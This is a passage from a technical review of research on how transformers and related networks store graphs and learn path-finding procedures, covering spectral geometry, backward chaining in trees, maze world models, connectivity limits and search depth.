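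They also compare weight norms, which matter for Varma and colleagues' efficiency argument. Both kinds of storage need a norm of about √|V|, with an extra factor of up to √2 for a table that holds both directions. That factor could slightly favour a geometry, but on small graphs a geometry also formed when the network trained on only one direction. The calculation for the table assumes vectors with one entry per node. The large networks did not have such vectors, so the calculation doesn't settle which storage has the smaller norm in them.

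Path questions shift the storage comparison slightly further in favour of a geometry. A network that relied on a table and memorised its path answers would have to store 7,500 first nodes in addition to the edges of the 50,000-node graph, whereas a geometry supplies those answers without extra storage. This saving can't explain why a geometry formed in the runs trained only on edges.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent support to the idea that token vectors can hold facts. It studies a one-layer transformer that memorises random one-to-one assignments of attributes to subjects, and proves that the vectors need to grow only logarithmically. Each subject's vector is a weighted sum of its attributes' vectors, and the feed-forward layer picks out the requested attribute. When the researchers gave the subjects suitable vectors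 for entirely new assignments, the same feed-forward layer worked without further training, so it had not stored the facts. But random assignments have no long paths, so this experiment doesn't test whether the vectors help with many-step questions.

### How edges alone can produce a map

To study how a geometry forms, Noroozizadeh and colleagues removed the lookup table. They used a simple version of Node2Vec, a method that assigns a vector to each node of a graph. The model has no other weights, and its score for an edge is the product of two node vectors. If V is the matrix with one row per node, a training step with learning rate η changes it by

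ΔV = ηCV, where C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ

A is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for every edge. Multiplying by D⁻¹ divides each row by the number of neighbours, so D⁻¹A contains the true probabilities of the next node. P contains the model's predictions.

An eigenvector of C is a pattern of values across the nodes that C only rescales, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. Each training step multiplies the part of V that follows this pattern by 1 + ηλ. At the start, the node vectors are random and nearly at right angles to each other. If they are also long enough, each node predicts mainly itself, and every eigenvalue of C is zero or negative. The eigenvalues are close to zero for patterns that change gradually from one node to the next and most negative for patterns that flip sign between every pair of neighbouring nodes.

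Excluding the pattern that gives every node the same value, the eigenvalues on the 15-node ring start between −0.17 and −3.96. If they stayed there, 500 steps at η = 0.01 would leave 42% of the most gradual patterns and about two billionths of the most jagged ones. But the eigenvalues rise as the node vectors become more alike. Those of the gradual patterns reach zero first, so these patterns stop shrinking while the others continue to fade. The ring ends up with two patterns, a sine and a cosine, which place its nodes on a circle. This happened with 100-dimensional vectors and no weight decay, so neither a shortage of dimensions nor a penalty on large weights caused it.

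The values for C, B, A, S, D, E and F in the earlier example are the most gradual non-constant pattern for that graph. They reflect distance because neighbouring nodes must have similar values while the pattern as a whole still varies. Long walks depend on the same patterns. The k-th power of the adjacency matrix counts the k-step walks between each pair of nodes, and its eigenvalues are the k-th powers of the original eigenvalues. If one pattern has an eigenvalue of 2 and another has 1, the first is twice as strong in the original matrix and 256 times as strong after eight steps.

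The argument is not a complete proof because it assumes that softmax leaves the patterns unchanged, which the researchers observed but did not derive. It has a larger gap for transformers. This version of Node2Vec cannot use a lookup table, so it shows how edges can produce a map, but not why a network that could use a table would learn the map instead. Transformers' maps are also less orderly than Node2Vec's, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that transformers mix the two kinds of storage.

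Deeper networks often also learn alternating patterns, which push neighbours' vectors apart and bring those of nodes two steps away closer together. With only gradual patterns, a node's vector matches itself best, so the network would predict the input node again. An alternating pattern lowers the input node's score. When the researchers added an edge from each node to itself, repeating the node became a correct answer, and most of the alternation disappeared. They suggest this could explain why identity examples, like those Lin and colleagues used, help with two-hop questions.

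*Geometric Memory Reproduction* (Poveda, 2026) informally tried to repeat the work, with mixed results. Networks trained to give the first node of a path on a graph of about 22 nodes finished with 100% accuracy on held-out questions when their vectors were trainable and 33% when they were frozen, but the frozen network had also reached 100% earlier in training. Networks that had to write whole paths got no held-out path right at any of five lengths. In a Node2Vec run, the vectors moved away from the expected patterns during training, although Poveda measured this differently from the original study. Graphs this small provide only a handful of test paths, so these results are weak evidence about graphs of 50,000 nodes.

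### Why both directions matter

The large networks needed each edge in both directions. With forward edges only, they struggled to write held-out paths from the centre or back towards it. With reversed edges only, they could often write the path backwards, which takes one lookup per step, on the smaller graphs, but failed to write it forwards.

The format of the examples may explain this result. The forward edge example B C trains the network to predict C after B. The last node of a path has no outgoing edge, so without reversed edges, the last node of a held-out path appears in training only as an answer, but the test uses it as the prompt. The reversed example C B trains the network with C as an input. If training contains only reversed edges, the network is never trained to predict B after A on a held-out path.

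This account is about how the network uses its vectors, but reversed edges might also affect the vectors themselves. On small graphs, a transformer formed a geometry when trained on edges in only one direction. Noroozizadeh and colleagues leave open whether the large networks trained without reversed edges failed to form a geometry or formed one they couldn't use.

### A minimal case of grokking?

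Noroozizadeh and colleagues propose that storing a graph this way is a minimal example of grokking. A lookup table can fit the edges within a few steps, while a geometry takes longer to learn. Small initial weights and weight decay favour the geometry, as they favour generalisation in other grokking experiments.

On the small graphs, however, every edge is in the training set, so there are no unseen examples on which accuracy could rise late. Only the arrangement of the vectors changes. This is closer to the circuit formation that Nanda and colleagues found while accuracy stayed flat than to grokking. Even that comparison is uncertain, because the fast table and the slow geometry came from different runs. The large graphs have held-out paths and could be used to test for grokking directly, but the paper's argument doesn't depend on a delay between training and test accuracy.

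The researchers also reinterpret grokking on two-hop questions as a late move from associative to geometric memory. Ye and colleagues' results partly support this, because accuracy rose as the vectors for the same bridge entity moved closer together. Wang, Yue and colleagues' graph fits less well, because the relations determine which endpoint is correct, so closeness on a map can't identify it. Their network seemed to need a second copy of the edges for its second lookup, so grokking there looks more like building a second table than replacing a table with a map.

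## Trees, shortest paths and mazes: which procedures the networks learn

A network that passes a test on new graphs must work out each path from the prompt. Its score doesn't show how, so researchers have examined the internal computations of networks that find paths in trees, small undirected graphs and mazes.

### Counting the trees

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and 1.2 million weights. The training data contained 150,000 binary trees, each with 16 nodes and edges running from a node to at most two children. The prompt lists the 15 edges in random order, then a goal with no children, then the root, from which every other node is reachable. The network writes the path from the root to the goal without any intermediate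 working. On 15,000 unseen trees, it got the whole path right 99.7% of the time.

Memorising prompts can't explain that score. The formula in the paper gives about 2 × 10²⁰ possible trees, but it counts different orderings of the same children separately and allows a node more than two children. A stricter count gives about 3 × 10¹⁷, which is still two trillion trees for every one in the training set.

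If we ignore the names of the nodes, however, there are only 24,631 shapes, so most test trees are probably renamed copies of training trees. To reuse a stored answer, the network would first have to match the new names to the old shape, which means working through the edges anyway. But the test can't show whether the network's procedure works on any tree or only on trees of 16 nodes.

### Climbing from the goal

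In a tree, every node except the root has exactly one incoming edge, so there is only one route from the goal back to the root. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the network follows this route one edge per layer, a procedure they call backward chaining.

Suppose part of a tree consists of the path R→A→B→C→G and a side branch R→X. The goal is G, and the network has to choose between A and X. It makes the choice at the final position in the prompt, which holds R:

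| Layer | What the attention head does | Node added at the final position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies each edge's start node to the position of its end node, and the goal to the final position | G |
| 2 | Finds the edge that ends at G | C |
| 3 | Finds the edge that ends at C | B |
| 4 | Finds the edge that ends at B | A |
| 5 | Finds the edge that ends at A | R |
| 6 | Stops climbing, because the route has reached R | None |

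The final position now holds the whole route, and the network outputs A, the node just below R. It then repeats the computation from A, where the climb is one edge shorter. The first layer only prepares the edges and the goal, so six layers can climb at most five edges.

Networks failed to learn this same backward trace on path-star graphs, possibly because the training data had a narrower range of choices. In a path-star graph, the only choice is always the same distance from the goal. Trees also have forks just above the goal, where a single backward step is enough, and the network can't get past a fork by copying. These easier cases may help the network learn the first backward step, but Brinkmann and colleagues did not track the order in which it learned the steps.

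### Swapping parts between trees

To check the account, the researchers first used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a fact from a network's vectors. After the first layer, the probes could recover every edge from the position of its end node. Their F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections, rose from 0.11 to 1.00.

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with causal scrubbing. If the head in layer 3 contributes only the node two edges above the goal, its output from any other tree with the same node in that place should work equally well. They made such swaps in each layer and measured how much of the network's performance survived:

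recovered share = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

L_model is the loss of the intact network, L_scrubbed is the loss after the swap, and L_random is the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. For paths of up to five edges, the recovered share was close to 100%. This is much stronger evidence for the proposed method than a high test score, because a network using another method would probably have failed after the swaps.

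### Paths longer than the climb

The 99.7% score includes paths of more than five edges, which the climb alone cannot cover. The network also climbs from other nodes in parallel and stores the resulting pieces of path at positions it no longer needs, such as commas, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. If the final position holds B→C→G and a register token holds A→E→B, the network can join them at B.

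The registers start climbing the tree before the goal appears in the prompt, so their starting points can't be selected to suit the goal. Replacing their contents after layer 4 with those from another tree did not change predictions up to four edges from the goal. The effect was minimal at five edges and substantial beyond that.

The last two layers add a shortcut that favours children that have children. The attention heads in these layers attend to every edge except those leaving the current node. Each of these edges raises the score of its start node and lowers the score of its end node. If every change has size 1 and the current node is R, then in the example A scores 1, B, C and X score 0, and G scores −1. The network correctly chooses A. If X had a child, though, X would also score 1 and tie with A.

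The shortcut works well on long paths because the trees are small. A path of 12 edges uses 13 of the 16 nodes, so at most three remain for side branches, and many of those branches end immediately. On a larger tree with equally long paths, side branches could be longer, and the shortcut would fail more often.

Brinkmann and colleagues examined one network, and only on prompts that list the tree's edges from the bottom up. They report its accuracy only after training, so it is unknown whether the network fitted its training trees before it generalised. It may have had the capacity to do so, since at Song and Ye's estimate of 0.785 bits per weight it could store about six bits per training tree, enough for six two-way choices.

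### The same climb with one layer

A network needs fewer layers if it outputs each step. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove this for trees in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*. Their simplified transformer has one layer and receives each edge as a ready-made pair of vectors, one for the start node and one for the end node.

To climb from G, the network compares G with the end node of every edge. It outputs the matching edge, C→G, and then looks for C. Training shapes the comparison so that identical nodes score α and different nodes score 0. In a 16-node tree, the first comparison has one match among 17 entries, so the match receives this share of the attention:

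e^α / (e^α + 16)

The share is 90% at α = 5 and 99.9% at α = 10. Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent leads to weights of this form, and that the network then solves unseen trees.

The network first writes the path from the goal to the root, then reverses it to give the path from the root to the goal. One attention head finds the next node, while a second keeps track of the stage and switches direction at the root. Brinkmann and colleagues' network climbs the tree entirely within a single prediction, so it needs depth instead of written steps.

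Huang and colleagues found backward tracing in path-star networks too, but only after changing the training objective. Yang and colleagues' training examples include the backward path, so their proof doesn't show that a network trained only on forward paths would learn to trace backward.

### Shortest paths from distances between edges

A two-layer transformer that climbed one edge per layer could take only one backward step. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) nevertheless trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in undirected graphs of up to 10 nodes, where a path can have up to nine edges. The networks reached 99.42% accuracy on unseen graphs. One-layer networks could not learn the task, though the paper gives no figures for them.

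Unlike in the tree experiment, no test graph could be a renamed copy of a training graph. Cohen and colleagues listed about 12 million graphs, no two with the same shape, and used 80% for training and 20% for testing. They drew about a million training questions, so they used at most about a tenth of the 9.6 million training graphs. They renamed the nodes and shuffled the edges every time they used a question. A 10-node graph has about 3.6 million possible namings, so a network could not have relied on stored prompts. A test graph may still differ from a training graph by only one edge.

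The network appears to give each edge a vector that reflects its place in the graph, as the networks with a stored path-star graph did for nodes. Here, the first layer has to compute new vectors for every prompt. The researchers found no sign of a step-by-step search.

The analysis uses the line graph, in which every edge of the original graph becomes a node. Two of these nodes are neighbours if the original edges share an endpoint. If we ignore the arrows in the five-edge example graph, A–B is a neighbour of A–F, G–B and B–C, while C–D is a neighbour only of B–C. A spectral embedding then assigns numbers to these nodes using the eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian:

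I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

A is the line graph's adjacency matrix, D holds each node's number of neighbours, and I is the identity matrix. The eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues change gradually from neighbour to neighbour. In the example, the first of them is:

| Edge | A–F | A–B | G–B | B–C | C–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.565 | 0.425 | 0 | −0.425 | −0.565 |

Cohen and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, Spectral Line Navigation. It repeats three steps until it reaches the target:

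1. Collect the edges at the current node and the edges at the target.
2. Measure the distance between every edge in one set and every edge in the other.
3. Cross the edge at the current node that is closest to any edge at the target.

To get from A to D, the algorithm first compares A–F, at a distance of 1.13 from C–D, with A–B, at 0.99. A–B is closer, so it moves to B. From B, the closest edge is B–C, at 0.14, so it moves to C and then along C–D to D. A longer path needs no extra layers, because each move is a single comparison. This fits the order of learning in training, when the networks first learned paths of one edge and then improved on all longer paths together.

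### How well the algorithm explains the network

In the second layer, some heads attend to the edges at the current node and others to the edges at the target, as the algorithm requires. Distances between the network's edge vectors also resembled the spectral distances, with a best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 for networks with one, two or four heads. A similarity of 1 would mean the two sets of distances are proportional.

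These figures come from averages over 100 renamed and reordered versions of each graph. In a single prompt, the vector for an early edge can't reflect edges listed later, so the match may be poorer.

The algorithm solved 99.32% of the test questions, almost the same share as the network. But one eigenvector was enough for only about 80% of the graphs. For the others, the researchers increased the number graph by graph, an adjustment the network doesn't get. Similar accuracy also doesn't show that the two fail on the same questions.

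Cohen and colleagues made one prediction from the algorithm, that to represent the full Laplacian, a network's vectors need more entries than the graph has edges. A 10-node graph can have 45 edges. Networks with vectors of 64 or more entries learned the task, while one with 32 did not. The 32-entry network did learn when graphs had at most 25 edges, but not at 35. These results agree with the prediction, but many other methods would also need larger vectors for graphs with more edges. The results also fit awkwardly with the finding that one eigenvector is usually enough.

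The evidence for this algorithm remains weaker than the evidence for backward chaining in trees until an experiment shows that editing the edge vectors changes the path in the predicted way. The study is also not evidence of grokking. Constant renaming leaves no fixed set of prompts to memorise, and Cohen and colleagues describe no period in which training accuracy had peaked but accuracy on unseen graphs was still lower.

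### Grokking-like transitions in mazes

A maze on a square grid is a graph whose nodes are cells and whose edges are openings between them. The grid itself never changes, so a network can store it in its weights, but it has to read the openings from each prompt. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained a network of 1.2 million weights on mazes without forks and one of 9.6 million on mazes with forks. Their accuracy on new mazes was uneven:

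| Test mazes | Smaller network, exact path | Smaller network, ended at target | Larger network, exact path | Larger network, ended at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 without forks | 38.3% | 87.1% | 38.7% | 64.5% |
| 6 × 6 with forks | 24.2% | 94.5% | 82.4% | 99.2% |
| 7 × 7 with forks | 36.7% | 76.6% | 29.3% | 98.4% |

Many paths reached the target only by going through walls. On the 7 × 7 mazes, 98.4% of the larger network's paths ended in the right cell, but fewer than 30% respected the walls.

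The researchers trained linear probes to read all the walls of a maze from a single vector, the one at the token that marks the start of the path. In the larger network, the probes worked best after the second layer. Across training checkpoints, their accuracy rose most when maze-solving performance rose most sharply. The smaller network never developed a clear representation of this kind.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues call these rises "grokking-like" and describe the link between representation and performance as suggestive but incomplete. They compare performance with probe accuracy, not training accuracy, so they don't establish that the network had fitted its training mazes before it improved on new ones, as grokking in the sense used here requires.

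It isn't clear that a gap could have opened. The paper reports both six passes and one pass through the larger network's five million training mazes. In a single pass, the network would see hardly any repeated mazes to memorise. Six passes would allow some memorisation, but by Song and Ye's estimate the network could store only about 1.5 bits per maze, which is too little for a path with several forks.

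Counting possible mazes is less decisive here than it was for trees, because the generator can't produce all of them. A 6 × 6 grid has about 3.3 × 10¹³ mazes in which exactly one path joins any two cells, or 6.5 million for each training maze. But the generator uses depth-first search, which visits all of a cell's neighbours before backing out of it, so it never produces, for example, a comb of six parallel dead ends joined along one side. The number it can produce is therefore smaller, possibly by a large factor.

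### Editing the maze inside the network

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) studied two better networks, each with six layers and about 19 million weights, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. The training mazes included full 5 × 5 grids, which allow at most 557,568,000 mazes with a single path between any two cells. The same generator limits apply, so the number of possible mazes is weaker evidence against memorisation than the number of possible trees. Changing the network's internal representation of the maze and observing how its path changes gives better evidence.

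In the prompt, a semicolon follows each opening between two cells. Heads in the first layer copy the two cells to the semicolon, much as the first layer of Brinkmann and colleagues' model joins the two ends of an edge. To isolate this information, Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each vector as a longer list of features, most of them zero. They identified the features that indicate particular openings.

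Setting such a feature to a high value should make the network act as if a wall had been removed, and setting it to zero should close an opening. Both edits could change the network's path, but adding openings worked better than removing them. In the network with 94.3% accuracy, one feature usually represented one opening. The network with 96.6% accuracy used a specific feature together with a general one for semicolons, and turning on the specific feature alone worked in 35% of cases.

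All the removal edits failed in the 96.6% network. To test a removal, the researchers had to start with a maze that had one more opening than the training mazes. The longer prompt alone made the network fail, because it had no trained vectors for the extra positions. When the researchers instead added an opening through its feature, the prompt did not get longer, and the network sometimes produced the right path. It could therefore solve some mazes that it could not solve from a prompt.

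These edits show that the networks use a representation of the openings, but not how they find a route through them. With the same representation, a network could climb backward, compare distances or use some other method. Spies and colleagues analysed the networks after training, so their results also don't show whether the earlier transitions were grokking.

### Other procedures in recent networks

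Two recent studies found procedures closer to textbook search, though not in transformers. *MINAR* (2026) examined a graph neural network, which passes information directly along edges, and extracted a circuit for the Bellman-Ford algorithm. The algorithm repeatedly updates the estimated distance d from the source to each node v:

d(v) ← min(d(v), d(u) + w(u, v)) for every edge u→v of length w(u, v)

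When the network learned Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search together, the same method revealed a shortcut.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) studies a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The network is recurrent, meaning it applies the same layers repeatedly, and it extends a plan forwards from the box and backwards from the target. In one level, the backward plan hit a wall, and negative activations spread back along it until another route took over. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network no longer backtracked and failed to find the solution. This is direct evidence of the network revising a plan, but it comes from a single level.

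*TACIT* (2026) argues that a transformer can solve mazes without sequential search. Its network works on image patches. In all 20 samples, the start, middle and end of the path appeared in the output at the same time step. The sample is small, and simultaneous output doesn't rule out a step-by-step computation inside the network's eight layers.

The tree task requires no backtracking because each node has only one parent. For the same reason, *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) argues that proofs about trees largely leave out genuine search, and it analyses depth-first search on directed graphs instead. In the five-edge graph, climbing backward from D leads to C and then B, but B has incoming edges from both A and G. The network must either track both possibilities or return to the second if the first fails. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports a way of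 tracking both, in which each layer merges sets of reachable nodes.

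## Connectivity and search: how the training graphs decide what is learned

A network can fail on new graphs even if it has not memorised its training graphs. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye (not the Ye who led the two-hop study), Fu and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs of 20 nodes, using each graph only once. The network had to decide, for every pair of nodes, whether a path joined them. On unseen graphs from the same generator, it almost always got every pair right. The researchers then tested it on graphs made of two separate ten-node halves, either both chains or both cliques, where every node in a clique has an edge to every other node in it. The network got almost none of these graphs entirely right.

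Unlike the connectivity networks that stored a single graph, this one receives a new graph each time, as an adjacency matrix. The graphs are undirected, and each pair of nodes has an edge with probability 0.08, so a typical graph has about 15 edges. There are about 7 × 10²¹ graphs with 15 edges, so memorisation can't explain the high score on unseen graphs. The network had learned a rule, but that rule did not work on chains and cliques.

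### A reach that triples with each layer

Two layers are enough to solve the chains. Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can answer every question correctly on graphs with a diameter of up to 3ᴸ. The diameter is the longest shortest path between any two connected nodes, counted in edges. The limit is 3 for one layer and 9 for two, and a chain of ten nodes has a diameter of 9.

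The method is equivalent to taking powers of the adjacency matrix A. If A also has a 1 for each node paired with itself, an entry of Aᵏ is positive exactly when the two nodes are at most k steps apart. The model starts with h = [I, A], where I is the identity matrix, and each layer appends

Attn(h) = (1/n) · ReLU(h W hᵀ) h

Here n is the number of nodes, W holds the layer's weights, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. If W is the identity matrix, h hᵀ is I + A², and multiplying by h gives I + A² and A + A³, so the highest power of A is 3. The next layer multiplies three matrices that each contain powers up to 3, so its highest power is 9.

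Suppose each node's vector stores a list of the nodes within r steps of it. Attention matches two nodes if their lists overlap, which can happen when they are up to 2r steps apart. Each node then adds the other's list, which extends up to r steps further, so its own list can cover 3r steps. By contrast, backward chaining in Brinkmann and colleagues' tree network gained only one edge per layer.

Ye and colleagues also prove that a model without negative weights can't exceed this limit. Either information spreads no faster than the limit allows, or the model sometimes connects nodes that have no path between them. In both cases, the model fails on some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1. Their trained networks could use negative weights but had the same limits. Networks with two and three layers were at least 99% accurate on pairs up to 9 and 27 steps apart, respectively, and unreliable beyond that.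 An ordinary two-layer transformer also reached its limit at 9 steps.

### The degree shortcut

Something other than capacity must therefore explain the failure on chains. Ye and colleagues prove that a layer's weights split into two parts if none of them are negative and renaming the nodes doesn't change how the layer works. One part computes the matrix powers. The other uses totals based on each node's degree (the number of edges it has) and ignores the routes through the graph.

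The simplest version of this second rule scores a pair of nodes by multiplying their degrees. It works fairly well on random graphs, because nodes with many edges usually belong to the same large connected group. But in a graph made of two separate ten-node cliques, every node has nine edges, so every pair scores 81, whether or not a path joins the two nodes. In a graph made of two separate chains, any two nodes that aren't at the ends of a chain score 4, whether they're on the same chain or different ones.

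Whether training strengthens the degree rule depends on the balance between two sums. Let b be the strength of the rule, Dᵢⱼ the amount by which strengthening it raises the score of the pair (i, j), and pᵢⱼ the network's estimate of the probability that a path joins them. The gradient is proportional to the average over training graphs of

Σ Dᵢⱼ (pairs with no path) − Σ Dᵢⱼ · (1 − pᵢⱼ)/pᵢⱼ (pairs with a path)

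If the result is positive, gradient descent lowers b. Once the matrix method can connect a pair, pᵢⱼ approaches 1 and the pair adds little to the second sum. At pᵢⱼ = 0.99, its factor there is about 0.01. But the matrix method gives no support to a connected pair beyond the limit, so pᵢⱼ may be as low as 0.01. The factor is then 99, and one such pair can outweigh 98 unconnected pairs whose scores the rule raises by the same amount. Training on graphs beyond the limit therefore strengthens the degree rule, while training on disconnected graphs within the limit weakens it.

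The theorem that the degree rule disappears assumes that this balance is positive, but doesn't prove that it is positive for every set of graphs within the limit. Weight decay adds to the pressure against the rule and removes the rule if the two sums are equal. If the training graphs reward the rule strongly enough, weight decay only limits its strength.

### Filtering by diameter

If this argument is right, removing the training graphs that a network is too shallow to solve should help. Ye and colleagues trained their ordinary two-layer transformer again, using only graphs with a diameter of at most 9. This time it solved the two-chain graphs and did better on the cliques. The filter removed the examples that had rewarded the shortcut, without adding any chain or clique test graphs to the training data.

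Filtering too strictly also caused problems. For one-layer networks, whose limit is 3, the researchers varied the largest diameter in the training set. With a maximum of 2, the networks solved short test chains but failed on longer ones. With a maximum of 3, they did well on both, and with 4, they struggled on both. With only a few training graphs beyond the limit, the networks still solved the test chains perfectly as long as the matrix method accounted for more than about 90% of the squared weights.

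The theory doesn't explain every failure. Without filtering, deeper transformers also failed on the chains and cliques. A three-layer network has a theoretical diameter limit of 27, and no 20-node graph has a diameter above 19, so none of its training graphs was too hard. Ye and colleagues argue that networks also need training graphs at their limit, which these networks lacked. But the one-layer networks whose training graphs also fell short of their limit could still solve graphs as large as those they had trained on, and some of the random graphs had paths as long as the test chains. Perhaps such paths were too rare for the deeper networks to learn from.

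### Questions that need a deeper search

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues tested how learning changes when long searches are rare in training. Each network receives a directed acyclic graph, a start and a goal, and has to output the next node on a path to the goal. They measure difficulty by the lookahead, the number of steps a network must search before it can choose the next node. The lookahead is the length of the path to the goal or of the longest other branch from the start, whichever is shorter. In the five-edge graph, the path from A to D has three edges, but the lookahead is 1 because one step is enough to find that F is a dead end.

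The naive generator puts the nodes in a random order and gives each one between one and four parents from the earlier nodes. With 41 nodes, the lookahead is usually 1 or 2 and almost never more than 6. A network that searches only a few steps ahead can therefore answer nearly every training question.

The balanced generator first chooses the lookahead uniformly at random. It builds a path of that length to the goal and adds other branches at least as long, so the network can't rule them out early. This would still leave a clue, because the start would be the only node with no incoming edge and every other node would have exactly one. The generator therefore adds a chain leading into the start, if there is room, and extra nodes with varying numbers of parents and children.

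Saparov and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on 883 million examples from each generator. They also used path-star graphs with varying numbers and lengths of paths. The table gives accuracy on unseen examples:

| Training graphs | Naive test | Lookahead 4 | Lookahead 5 | Lookahead 12 | Lookahead 14 | Lookahead 16 | Lookahead 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99% | 93% | 26% | 40% | 51% | 50% | 49% |
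| Path-star | 65% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 67% | 49% |

The network trained on naive graphs scored almost perfectly on the naive test, so testing it only on graphs from the same generator would have missed the problem. Its accuracy rose from 26% to about 50% at longer lookaheads because the graphs had fewer branches. Under the generator's rules, guessing evenly among the branches would score about 23% at a lookahead of 5 and 50% at 20.

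The test set excludes exact copies of training examples but not copies with renamed nodes. With 41 nodes and a lookahead of 20, there is room only for the start node and two chains of 20 edges, so every test graph has the same shape. The high score at that lookahead therefore doesn't show whether the model can handle new shapes.

Saparov and colleagues' networks succeeded with path-star training, but Xu and colleagues' networks failed on five-node paths even when they too had to predict only the first node. Saparov and colleagues used far more examples, let every position attend to the whole prompt, and included short paths alongside long ones. They did not test which of these differences mattered.

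### What each layer computes

Saparov and colleagues propose that the trained networks merge paths. Each node's vector stores a set of nodes reachable from that node, and attention expands this set by adding the set of a node already in it. In the five-edge graph, B's set starts with C, and C's set starts with D. Merging C's set into B's adds D, while F's set stays empty, so the network can choose B over F. On longer paths, each layer can double the number of steps covered. Some networks instead stored the nodes that can reach each node, and searched backwards from the goal.

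To test this, the researchers changed individual attention weights and input tokens and checked which changes affected the answer. For the network trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 20, they could trace a chain of merges to the output in 92–99% of examples, depending on the lookahead, compared with at most 5% for an untrained network.

This is weaker evidence of successful search than it appears. In the network trained on naive graphs, the same method found path merging in 88% of lookahead-5 examples, yet the network answered only 26% of such questions correctly. Evidently, information about the right path can reach a network's output even when the network predicts another branch.

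The merges also explain why a network trained on lookaheads up to 12 did well only up to 14. Its six layers could cover 64 steps if each doubled the reach, but the network often merged smaller sets than the largest available because its training questions never required searching that far.

### Size, distance and lookahead

Larger graphs were harder to learn even with balanced data. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks with 14 random seeds per graph size and 236 million examples per run. As the maximum graph size rose towards 50 nodes, the share of seeds that reached 99.5% training accuracy fell almost to zero. The unsuccessful runs failed to fit the training distribution, so this is not a failure to generalise. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, networks with 60 million weights did not need fewer examples to learn the task than those with 0.9 million.

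The experiment doesn't establish that the number of nodes was the cause. In the balanced generator, the largest possible lookahead is about half the number of nodes, so larger graphs also allow deeper searches. The larger networks had longer vectors, so the experiment also doesn't show whether more layers would have helped.

Three directed graphs with 21 nodes each show how differently size, distance and lookahead can behave:

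| Branches from the start | Nodes | Longest distance | Lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 edges to the goal, and a dead end of one edge | 21 | 19 | 1 |
| Two of ten edges | 21 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten of two edges | 21 | 2 | 2 |

A test that only adds nodes can therefore make the search deeper or shallower, or leave its depth unchanged. Ye and colleagues' filter isolates diameter well because it changes the permitted diameter while keeping the number of nodes fixed. Saparov and colleagues' lookahead test keeps the maximum size fixed, but it has fewer branches when they are longer. An experimenter could measure the effect of size alone by fixing the lookahead (at 5, say) and the number of branches, then adding nodes elsewhere.

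In another experiment, the networks learned to write out a depth-first search one step at a time. Given the nodes visited so far, they had to predict the next one, which could mean backtracking from a dead end. Three layers were enough to learn this for every graph size tested, but larger graphs still took more training.

The format of the examples also affected accuracy. With ordinary padding, a seven-layer network was 100% accurate when it did not have to backtrack, but 15% accurate at the longest backtracking distance. Inserting padding at random places between the visited nodes during training raised accuracy at that distance to 87%.

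### Transfer to larger graphs and new targets

In a student project, *Off-Distribution Generalization of Transformers for Shortest Paths*, Wang, Westover and Zhao tested whether a skill learned on small graphs transfers to larger ones. They first trained an 11-layer transformer to predict the distance between nodes 1 and 2 in graphs of 3 to 15 nodes. They then fine-tuned it, using only graphs of 3 to 7 nodes, to predict the distance from node 1 to other nodes on a shortest path between nodes 1 and 2.

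| Test targets | Graph size | Mean squared error | Typical error in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes 3–7, on the path | 3–15 | 0.102 | 0.3 |
| Nodes 3–15, on the path | 3–15 | 0.145 | 0.4 |
| Nodes 3–7, anywhere | 3–7 | 61.4 | 7.8 |
| Nodes 3–7, anywhere | 3–15 | 47.1 | 6.9 |
| Nodes 3–15, anywhere | 3–15 | 72.9 | 8.5 |

The new skill transferred to larger graphs as long as the target was on the path. However, the network's original training had included graphs of that size, so the test doesn't show that the skill transfers to sizes absent from training.

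The failure on other targets was just as clear on small graphs, so graph size did not cause it. Fine-tuning had included only targets that node 1 can reach, but other targets may be unreachable. The students say that unreachable pairs have a label of 15 in their training plots. A network that predicts a short distance for such a target makes a very large squared error, so unreachable targets may account for much of the failure. The project doesn't report results for these targets separately.

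### A proof for depth-first search

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi prove that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from renamed copies of one graph and apply it to every directed graph with the same number of nodes. The training graph has a short chain that leads to a node with several dead-end children. In the training sequence, the search visits each child, returns to the parent node after each one, and then goes back up the chain.

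The first layer joins the two ends of each edge in the prompt. In the second layer, one attention head raises the scores of the current node's children and cancels the scores of those already visited. Another head gives a lower score to the node the search came from. The network therefore moves to an unvisited child if there is one and otherwise backtracks.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

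- The first layer is already in place, and training changes only the weights that decide where the second layer attends.
- Those weights start from small values with a particular pattern.
- Training averages over all renamings of the graph and uses infinitely small steps.

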